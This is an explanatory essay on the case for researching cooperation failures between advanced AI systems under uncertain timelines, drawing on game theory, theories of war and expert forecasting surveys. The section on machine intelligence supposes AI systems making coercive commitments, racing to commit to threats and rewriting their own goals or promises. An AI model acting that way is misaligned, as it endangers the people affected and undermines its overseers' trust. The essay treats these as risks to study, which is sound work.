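# Is It Worth Researching Cooperation Failures Before We Know When Transformative AI Arrives or What Form It Takes?

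## The argument and the terms it uses

Research on cooperation among AI systems is about how powerful systems, or the people and governments that use them, could get into conflicts that leave every party worse off, and how to prevent such conflicts. Most AI safety research is about whether a single system does what its operators want. But two systems that each do what their operators want can still end up in a ruinous conflict if those operators want incompatible things.

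Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out a programme for this research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation concerned with worst-case risks from advanced AI. An obvious objection was that nobody in 2020 could say when AI powerful enough to matter on this scale would arrive, or what it would be like. Clifton's one-sentence answer was that the potential consequences are enough to motivate work on the risks today, "despite considerable uncertainty about the timeline to TAI" (transformative AI) and about the nature of its development. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Overview*, the agenda still influences its priorities in 2026.

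The sentence depends on four premises, and Clifton defends them unevenly. One is that the stakes are very large, because losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the capabilities of the parties. Another is that both the date and the form of TAI are uncertain. The agenda cites a 2018 survey of researchers by Grace and colleagues on the date, and describes possible forms ranging from unified systems that pursue their own goals to Eric Drexler's picture of people assisted by many specialised AI services.

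The argument also depends on research that stays useful whatever form transformative AI takes. Clifton therefore keeps much of the discussion abstract and picks questions that apply to many kinds of interaction, but admits that the resulting formal tools may be of limited use for the systems engineers actually build, especially black-box machine learning systems. Worse, a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective.

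The last premise, that it is better to start the work now than later, gets the least argument, though the agenda offers some scattered support. Parts of today's machine learning may survive into TAI, which would make present experiments directly relevant. Even if they do not, the experiments may still lay groundwork. Early choices may also limit later ones (path dependence). For instance, whether engineers make systems transparent to one another could determine which peaceful ways of bargaining remain available. The argument needs some premise of this kind, because high stakes do not justify research today if present work cannot affect the outcome or if later work could prevent the catastrophe just as well.

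### Two readings of the claim

This argument has two versions that are easy to confuse. In the weaker version, uncertainty lowers the expected value of the research, but the stakes are high enough to justify it anyway. There may be only a modest chance that TAI arrives while present research still matters, and only a modest chance that the research fits the systems that arrive. If the potential loss is large enough, the work can still be worth doing. Better information about when TAI will arrive or what form it will take might well strengthen the case.

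In the stronger version, uncertainty is a reason to start now, because if we don't know when TAI will arrive, we can't rule out that it will arrive soon. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, came close to this when explaining why the funder Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky held that the only defensible position on when TAI would arrive was to be very uncertain, but still put the probability of TAI within 20 years at 10% or more. That estimate was important to how highly Open Philanthropy planned to rank AI risk. AI risk would probably have remained a focus area without it, so the post also contains the weaker argument.

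The stronger version of the argument depends on the probability that TAI arrives early, and uncertainty in itself adds nothing to it. Suppose two forecasters in 2020 both give 2070 as their median date. One has an 80% interval (the range between the dates thought 10% and 90% likely) of 2060 to 2080, and the other has one of 2030 to 2130. The second forecaster has to plan for a one-in-ten chance of TAI within a decade, while the first can nearly ignore that possibility. But a third forecaster who felt sure of 2030 would have more reason to hurry than either, so uncertainty is a reason to start early only when compared with confidence in a late date.

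The reasoning about TAI's date also does not apply to its form. Not knowing whether TAI will consist of agents or services gives no reason to expect it sooner, and it makes any particular piece of research less likely to fit the TAI that arrives. This uncertainty favours starting early only if early design decisions help to settle the form, which is a claim about path dependence and needs its own evidence. Clifton's word "despite" commits the agenda only to the weaker version of the argument.

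### What counts as transformative AI

Clifton takes the definition of TAI from Karnofsky: AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which a technology passes if it fits any one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
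- AI systems that could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of world wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI that becomes advanced enough to drive such a transition itself.

The test concerns a system's effects, so a system of any design could meet it. The system would not need a human-like mind or even broad abilities. One that greatly sped up a few important areas of science could qualify even if it were poor at most other things. Some of the uncertainty about form therefore comes from the definition, which Karnofsky deliberately made more inclusive than "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence".

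Other writers use the term more loosely. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) notes that some mean a change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others mean something far more drastic. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* makes clear that the funder means the more drastic kind, and repeats the estimate of at least a 10% chance by 2036. The argument for early research depends on that meaning, because the premise about stakes would need a separate defence if TAI meant only a change on the scale of electricity.

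### Cooperation failures and social dilemmas

Clifton uses "cooperation failures" to mean potentially catastrophic inefficiencies in interactions among actors equipped with TAI. An interaction is inefficient, in the economic sense, if another outcome would have left at least one party better off and none worse off. These failures include destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. The actors may be AI systems or humans assisted by narrow but powerful tools.

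Coercion fits the definition less neatly than conflict does. In a threat game from the agenda, a target who gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5, so the payoff is transferred and nothing is wasted. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Both would have done better without the threat. The inefficiency comes mainly from carrying out threats that have failed.

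The agenda gives social dilemmas an exact definition, following the sociologists Macy and Flache. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives R; if both defect, each receives P. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

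- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats an arrangement in which the players exploit each other half the time.
- At least one of greed = T − R and fear = P − S is greater than zero.

Greed is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear is what a player avoids losing by defecting against a defector. The agenda illustrates the definition with three classic games.

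| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0 | −1 | 1 | −10 | 1 | −9 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma meets every condition because −1 exceeds both −2 and −3, twice −1 exceeds the sum of 0 and −3, and greed and fear are both 1. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If the other defects, the player gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so both defect and get −2, although each would have got −1 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Political scientists have long modelled arms races this way. Both states would prefer that both disarm, but neither wants to disarm while its rival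 builds.

Cooperation fails less reliably in the other two games. Stag Hunt involves only fear, so two players who trust each other can cooperate without either wanting to deviate. Chicken involves only greed, since each driver wants the other to swerve. (The agenda's payoffs for Chicken give 2R = T + S, so strictly they narrowly miss the third condition.) In one equilibrium of Chicken, both players choose at random, and with these payoffs each drives straight one time in ten. They crash in one game out of a hundred, and each loses 10 when they do.

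AI researchers also use these conditions. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) extends them to situations that unfold over time, where cooperation is a course of behaviour rather than a single choice. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies them to players with unequal payoffs.

### Why rational parties fight

Simple games like these leave out much of what states on the edge of war can do, such as negotiate for months, watch each other and hide things. For such cases Clifton draws on international relations, above all *Rationalist Explanations for War*, in which Fearon (1995) asks why states that take the costs of war into account ever fight. Because war is destructive, there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

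In Fearon's illustration, two parties must divide $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full amount. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if side A would win with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the stake, both prefer any peaceful division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. An explanation of war between rational parties has to show why they fail to agree on a division in this range, and Fearon considers three such explanations.

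**Private information.** If each party felt certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. Rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so this kind of disagreement must come from something one side knows and the other does not. Talking may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. In 1904 Russian leaders thought victory over Japan was almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan of attack. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the quality of Japanese forces, and Japan would have spoiled its plan by explaining it.

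A **lack of credible commitment** means that neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain, even when both can see it is a good one. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop him. Repeated dealings do not help, since the one who is betrayed may not live to retaliate.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that a fast shift in power creates the same difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two parties share a benefit of 1 every year. Each values next year's benefit at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. Either can fight once for all of it, but fighting destroys a fifth of its value, leaving 8. The stronger party would win today with probability 0.9, so war is worth 7.2 to it. If the weaker party's chance of winning will rise from 0.1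 to 0.8 by next year, it will then be able to secure 6.4 by force and will accept no less. The most it can credibly offer today is this year's whole benefit plus what will be left over later, which comes to 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6.4) = 4.24. That is less than 7.2, so the stronger party attacks now. If the weaker party's chance rose only to 0.2, its credible offer would be 8.56, enough to keep the peace. A sudden advance in one state's AI could cause a shift as destabilizing as the one to 0.8. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's reasons to that rivalry and gives commitment problems the most weight.

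**Indivisible stakes**, such as a throne that two claimants cannot share, are one proposed explanation for war. Fearon thought this explanation coherent but weak, because states can usually add side payments, link the dispute to other issues or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell denied that indivisibility is a separate explanation. He argued that war over an indivisible prize is itself a lottery, and that both sides would be better off drawing lots with the same odds, since that avoids the destruction of war. The obstacle must therefore be that the loser may refuse to accept the result.

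### The simulated conflict

Clifton adapts Powell's argument into an AI-related example. Two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Country A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. War is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. Each prefers this to surrendering for nothing, so both fight. Now suppose both countries trust a shared war simulator in which A wins 60% of runs. They could run it once and award the territory to the winner. That lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, because neither loses 15 by fighting. Because the odds match those of the war, the lottery is better even for a side that enjoys taking risks.

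The countries will accept the lottery only if they roughly agree on the odds, though the savings from avoiding war leave room for some disagreement. A will take any lottery that gives it at least a 45% chance, and B will take any that gives A at most 75%. But if A believed it had an 80% chance of winning a war and B believed its own chance was 60%, A would demand 65% and B 45%. Those demands total 110%, so no lottery could meet both. With these costs, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 130%.

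A good simulator could settle such disagreements only if it had honest data about both armies, and each side has the same incentive to mislead that kept Japan and Russia from agreeing. Clifton cites a result by Fey and Ramsay for the case in which each side knows only its own military strength but both know the costs of war. In that case, a peaceful settlement that either side is free to reject exists only if war is costly enough, because the settlement has to compensate each side as if it were the strongest it might be.

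The loser must also honour the draw, and this looks like the harder requirement. If the simulator gives the territory to A, B holds nothing but can still expect 25 from a real war. If it gives the territory to B, A can still expect 45 from fighting. Each country must therefore face a penalty for breaking the agreement, greater than 25 for B and greater than 45 for A, or it will attack after losing.

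### What machine intelligence might change

After setting aside indivisibility, Clifton treats the difficulty of making credible commitments and private information as the most plausible reasons for rational parties to fight. Machine intelligence might alter both, and Clifton expects changes in three abilities.

The ability to make **credible commitments** comes first. People bind themselves through contracts, courts and reputation. AI systems might open parts of their internal workings to inspection, or build devices that enforce a promise. A system entering a lottery could then bind itself in advance to accept a loss. Research on program equilibrium studies programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. The same ability can also make threats credible. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both drivers do it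 at once, they crash. Clifton worries about such "commitment races" between AI systems or their overseers, and notes that transparency could reduce or intensify them, since a commitment is less useful when others can't see it. A 2026 article by Anthony DiGiovanni, listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, starts from the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments unavailable to humans.

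A second change concerns **self-modification** and the creation of successors. A person can promise not to retaliate but cannot delete the wish to. An AI system might rewrite its own goals, or hand a negotiation to a successor built with different ones. A proposal called surrogate goals builds on this possibility to divert threats towards something harmless. But a system that can rewrite itself can presumably rewrite its promises too, so the other party would want assurance about every later version as well as the present one, a difficulty human bargainers seldom face.

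The third is the ability to **model other agents**. If one system can inspect another, or simulate it well, less information stays private, and something like the trusted war simulator becomes conceivable. How well this works depends on the counterpart. Systems with limited computing power cannot be certain what a complicated program will do, even if they can read its code. People are also hard to predict. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a division of money and the other can only accept or reject it, human players typically reject unfair offers and get nothing, which standard theory rules out for a one-off game. Clifton thinks such habits could persist wherever humans stay involved in decisions, and perhaps in AI systems that learn by training alongside one another. A bargainer that modelled such a counterpart as a rational agent would make a low offer, expect it to be accepted,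 and end up in the conflict both sides wanted to avoid.

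## What surveys of researchers say about arrival dates

Clifton's evidence that the date of TAI was uncertain came from a 2016 survey by Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and several colleagues. They asked published AI researchers when machines would outperform people at everything, and Grace has repeated the survey three times since. A standing panel of experts now answers similar questions every month.

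None of these surveys covers TAI as Karnofsky defined it. Their questions are mostly about what machines will be able to do, while his definition depends on how much the world changes. The answers are still relevant to both versions of the argument for early research, because the weaker version is based on the date being uncertain and the stronger one depends on a substantial probability that TAI arrives soon.

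### How a timeline survey works

For the 2023 survey, Grace's team wrote individually to around 20,000 people, everyone they could find contact details for who had published at any of six leading venues (Grace, 2025, *FAQ*). The 2022 survey had used only two of those venues, the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. Choosing people by publication record stops the organisers from hand-picking experts whose opinions they already know.

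The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, a response rate of 15%. A low rate can bias the results if respondents think differently from non-respondents. The team tried to limit this by paying respondents and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They also compared respondents with non-respondents on traits they could look up. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied 84% as often as the average and expected human-level AI sooner, so full participation would probably have made the survey's dates slightly earlier.

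*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. So enthusiasts and worriers probably did not dominate the sample, but most of the dates came from people who had given the question little thought before the survey.

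Grace's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. HLMI is easier to reach than TAI in that nobody has to put the machines to use, but much harder in that they must be able to do every task. One of Karnofsky's tests for TAI requires only that AI could do the jobs that earn more than half of the world's wages.

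Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed years and estimate the chance of HLMI within, usually, 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers either way. But in 2023, the fixed-probability group put the 50% point 17 years away, while the fixed-year group put it 34 years away. The fixed-year version also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. The published dates combine both groups' answers.

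Finally, the team turns thousands of answers into one forecast. They fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. Call the result for person i Fᵢ(t), the probability that this person gives to arrival within t years. The combined forecast is the plain average of these curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

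The averaged curve can reach 50% much earlier than the midpoint of the respondents' medians. In an invented example, two respondents have exponential curves, the simplest kind of gamma curve. One gives a 50% chance of arrival within 10 years, the other within 100. The midpoint of their medians is 55 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50% after only 26, when the first respondent's curve is at about 84% and the second's is at about 16%. The averaged curve reaches 10% after 2.9 years, and nine tenths of that 10% comes from the first respondent. A combined forecast of "10% by 2027" could therefore come from many people who each think arrival by 2027 is unlikely, or from a few who are nearly certain of it.

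### Results from 2016 to 2023

The 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), was much smaller than the 2023 survey. The table also gives dates for a second milestone, the full automation of labour.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

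The forecast date for HLMI barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the second and third surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The change in sample does not seem to explain the jump, since the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had similar views to the others. Forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, moved far less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, respondents brought 21 forward and pushed 11 back, and the average shift was one year. Distant dates have more room to move than near ones, but researchers evidently changed their minds much more about HLMI than about the specific tasks.

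Individual forecasts for HLMI varied widely in both 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues attribute the narrower confidence interval around the 2023 average to the larger sample, which makes the average more precise but does not mean that respondents agreed more. In all three surveys, researchers who were undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who were undergraduates in North America. Where someone studied is not evidence about AI, so at least some of the spread must come from something other than technical knowledge.

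Grace ran a fourth edition of the survey in 2024. In October 2025 she said the results were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog still had none in January 2026. The 2023 figures appear to be the latest the series has published, so they reflect opinion from three years ago.

### One event with two dates

The survey defines full automation of labour as the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Like HLMI, it concerns feasibility and excludes jobs that require a human being. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what occupation could be left. If anything, full automation should come first. Yet respondents in 2023 put it 69 years after HLMI, and those in 2022 put it 104 years after.

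Grace and colleagues do not know why the two forecasts are 69 years apart, but they point to some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues undisturbed, so those answering about labour may have allowed for wars or bans. But they would have to expect a great deal of disruption to account for the whole gap. The order of the questions looks like a better explanation. Before respondents were asked about full automation, they had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, so they already had a hard case in mind. Some may also think of a job as more than its tasks, because it involves being trusted or taking responsibility.

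The wording of the questions changed the forecasts more than a year of dramatic news about AI did. The HLMI date moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, while giving respondents fixed years instead of fixed probabilities moved it by 17 and asking about occupations moved it by 69. Most respondents probably had no date in mind before the survey and worked one out from whatever the question made them think about.

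The surveys are more reliable when they repeat a question with similar respondents, because the same distortions should affect both sets of answers. The forecast dates for both milestones moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, which is decent evidence that researchers had come to expect faster progress. The earlier record is less clear. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. Of the 18 tasks on the 2016 list, 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

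Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, which provides an indirect check on the forecasts. Extending those rates into the future gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This gives some reason to prefer the HLMI answers, though the calculation ignores any acceleration and applies to one area at a time.

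Another survey asked about methods rather than dates. For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 475 people, most of them academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work. Seventy-six percent thought this unlikely or very unlikely. This result is more relevant to the form TAI will take than to when it will arrive, because someone can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect the missing ideas within a few years. If the majority is right, research tied closely to the systems of 2025 is less likely to apply to TAI.

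### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the most recent survey of expert opinion on arrival dates. The institute ran the survey, the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveys 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute chose them for their standing, whereas Grace's team wrote to every author it could reach. Panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and explained their forecasts in writing. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting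 world events.

For Wave 8, AGI meant a commercially available system that passes two tests:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This is an easier target than HLMI in most ways, because it excludes physical work and allows the system to fall short on a tenth of the tasks and to cost more than a person.

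Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then said when this would happen if it happened at all. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. Assuming it does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a probability of 80% and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

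The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century that AGI exists. Multiplying each conditional figure by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The forecast is rough because it combines medians of separate answers, so it may not match any single expert's view. The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, which is later than the 2047 that Grace's respondents gave for HLMI, a harder milestone, even though the panel answered two and a half years after them. The surveys asked different groups different questions. Panelists had to say when most of their colleagues would accept that AGI existed, which could be some time after the technology arrived.

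The institute's account also defines the threshold in two ways. The main text puts it at the 90th percentile of professionals, while a footnote describes a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's threshold is higher, at least in terms of the people the system has to beat.

The wave measured how opinion had changed since 2025 with a question about AI's impact instead of AGI dates. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among participants in both the first and eighth waves, the experts' average forecast for the level AI would reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These net changes are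 small, but some individual forecasts moved by more than one level, with 15% of participants raising theirs and 11% lowering theirs.

This scale comes closer to Karnofsky's definition than any AGI question does, because it measures how much the world changes. In 2026 experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 in 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10, which adds up to a 35% chance of a change on about the scale of the agricultural revolution within 14 years. The superforecasters' figures add up to 31.5%. The match with TAI is not exact, since the panel's examples for level 9 include the printing press as well as the Industrial Revolution. Even so, these experts saw a substantial chance of something like TAI by 2040, while putting agreed AGI a decade or more later. They may expect AI to transform society before it can do nearly everything, which Karnofsky's definition allows, or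 the gap may only reflect that the two questions are loosely connected.

In a wave held a few weeks later, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress adds to the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. On that view, the futures that leave the least time for cooperation research are also the most dangerous, which is a reason to pay particular attention to the early dates.

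### The disputed scenario question

The panel's first wave introduced the slow and rapid scenarios, and the institute's first report of the answers was wrong. Panelists read descriptions of three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The original paper by Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

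The survey had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, so their answers were not those probabilities. Effective Altruism Forum user Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how much it could matter.

Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The panelist also thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% likely to if it doesn't. The panelist should then put the probability that the panel chooses "rapid" at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. So a panelist's forecast of the panel's verdict can be well above their own estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

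The actual question was even less direct, because it asked for a share of votes. Someone who expects a large share in one future and a small share in another has to report a single number, and the best number depends on how the institute scores the answers. The institute penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the average of the possible shares, which titotal puts at about 35% in a similar example. If it penalised the size of the error instead, the best answer would be the median, about 20%. Few panelists probably worked this out at the end of a question more than three pages long, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it.

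The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the question. It argued that people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the panel's vote will be clear, so the institute can score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the paper, added that asking panelists about their colleagues yields useful information even from those who will never change their own verdict. He also objected that the paper's main findings rested on many other questions, and titotal accepted that the error did not undermine the rest of the report. Being able to score the forecasts is a good reason to include a question of this kind, but it does not help anyone interpret the 23%, and correcting the report could not establish which question the panelists thought they were answering. Titotal recommended also asking panelists directly for their own views, which would have avoided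 the problem.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, which other forecasters did not expect until later. Panelists were told to choose the best match, so a world with less progress would still count as slow. But presenting that much progress as the minimum may have influenced what panelists thought a cautious forecast should look like.

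The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the most serious part of this problem because panelists give the probability that a majority will agree, rather than combining several possible vote shares into one figure. Their answers still depend on beliefs about the panel as well as beliefs about AI. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will resist the label for a decade should answer 2045.

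### How far to rely on the dates

The argument for starting research early depends more on the early end of the forecasts than on the median dates, which are the least reliable part of these surveys. The wording of the question makes less difference at the early end. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% mark. LEAP's figures imply about a 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039. On each of these questions, the combined forecast gives at least a 10% chance of arrival within about 15 years of the survey. In 2016, Karnofsky gave TAI the same probability over 20 years.

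Most experts may not hold this view, because a confident minority can supply most of the early probability in an average, as in the example of the two exponential curves. Anyone who thinks that minority is badly mistaken has reason to choose a lower figure, and the published averages cannot show whether that choice is right.

The dates can also differ by decades depending on who is surveyed. In a 2025 survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants gave a median of 2030 for a version of HLMI limited to cognitive tasks. Most respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expected AGI-like systems within a few years. Some of the difference must come from the definitions, but people who choose to enter an AI forecasting exercise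 may also expect earlier dates than the average conference author.

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so past accuracy cannot be used to choose between these groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats this lack of a track record as the most important limitation of expert surveys. Records on shorter-term questions do not help much yet, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people with early and late timelines did about equally well. Experts have underestimated some near-term progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after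 the survey closed.

Disagreement is easier to measure, because it can be calculated from the answers themselves. Murphy and colleagues divided the variation in LEAP forecasts into the uncertainty each forecaster expressed and the differences between forecasters. Suppose one person's forecast centres on 20 years and another's on 60, each with a standard deviation of 20 years. The average variance within the forecasts is 20², or 400. The two centres each lie 20 years from their mean of 40, so the variance between them is also 400, and each source accounts for half the total. In the panel's actual forecasts, 49% of the variation was within forecasters and 51% was between them.

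The experts disagreed sharply. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Professional background explained little of this disagreement, since computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups.

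A larger survey would estimate the average more precisely, but individual forecasters would remain as unsure as before and would disagree as much. This variation supports Clifton's premise that the date is uncertain more strongly than any of the medians does, because the support doesn't depend on which expert turns out to be right.

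## Forecasts based on measured progress

A forecaster can measure how fast AI is improving, instead of asking people for their opinions, and calculate when it will reach a stated level if the trend continues. The forecaster must decide what to measure, how to fit the trend, what level counts as arrival, and how much to allow for AI speeding up its own development. Each decision can change the forecast date by years. But because the decisions are explicit, a reader who doubts the date can identify which ones they disagree with.

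### How a trend becomes a date

Many of these forecasts use the time horizon, a measure published by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026.

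That month the AI Futures Project revised its forecast for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's best guess is that an automated coder requires an 80% horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

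The horizon must double 9.4 times to grow from three hours to 2,000 hours, about one working year. METR used to estimate that it doubled every seven months, which would put the automated coder in late 2031. Kokotajlo thought it was now doubling every four months, which would put the automated coder in mid-2029. He had previously set the threshold at three years, but lowered it because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower threshold brings the date forward by six months. The project's full model also allows growth to accelerate, and his median forecast was mid-2028.

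The trend depends on which years the forecaster uses. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post forecast a return to a slower pace once reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

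The growth rate of a total can also rise when the growth rates of its parts don't. Revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Todd (2026) pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tenfold. Total growth sped up largely because Anthropic had come to account for a bigger share of revenue. Epoch AI prepares its capability data in four ways to check whether an apparent acceleration still appears. One version includes only record-breaking models, and another only the main releases from three developers.

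The same systems also have very different horizons on different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds a much larger gap in data OpenAI and Google released on their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, the horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The stricter reliability standard may explain part of the difference, because a system that fails a quarter of real tasks for reasons unrelated to their length cannot reach 80% even on short tasks.

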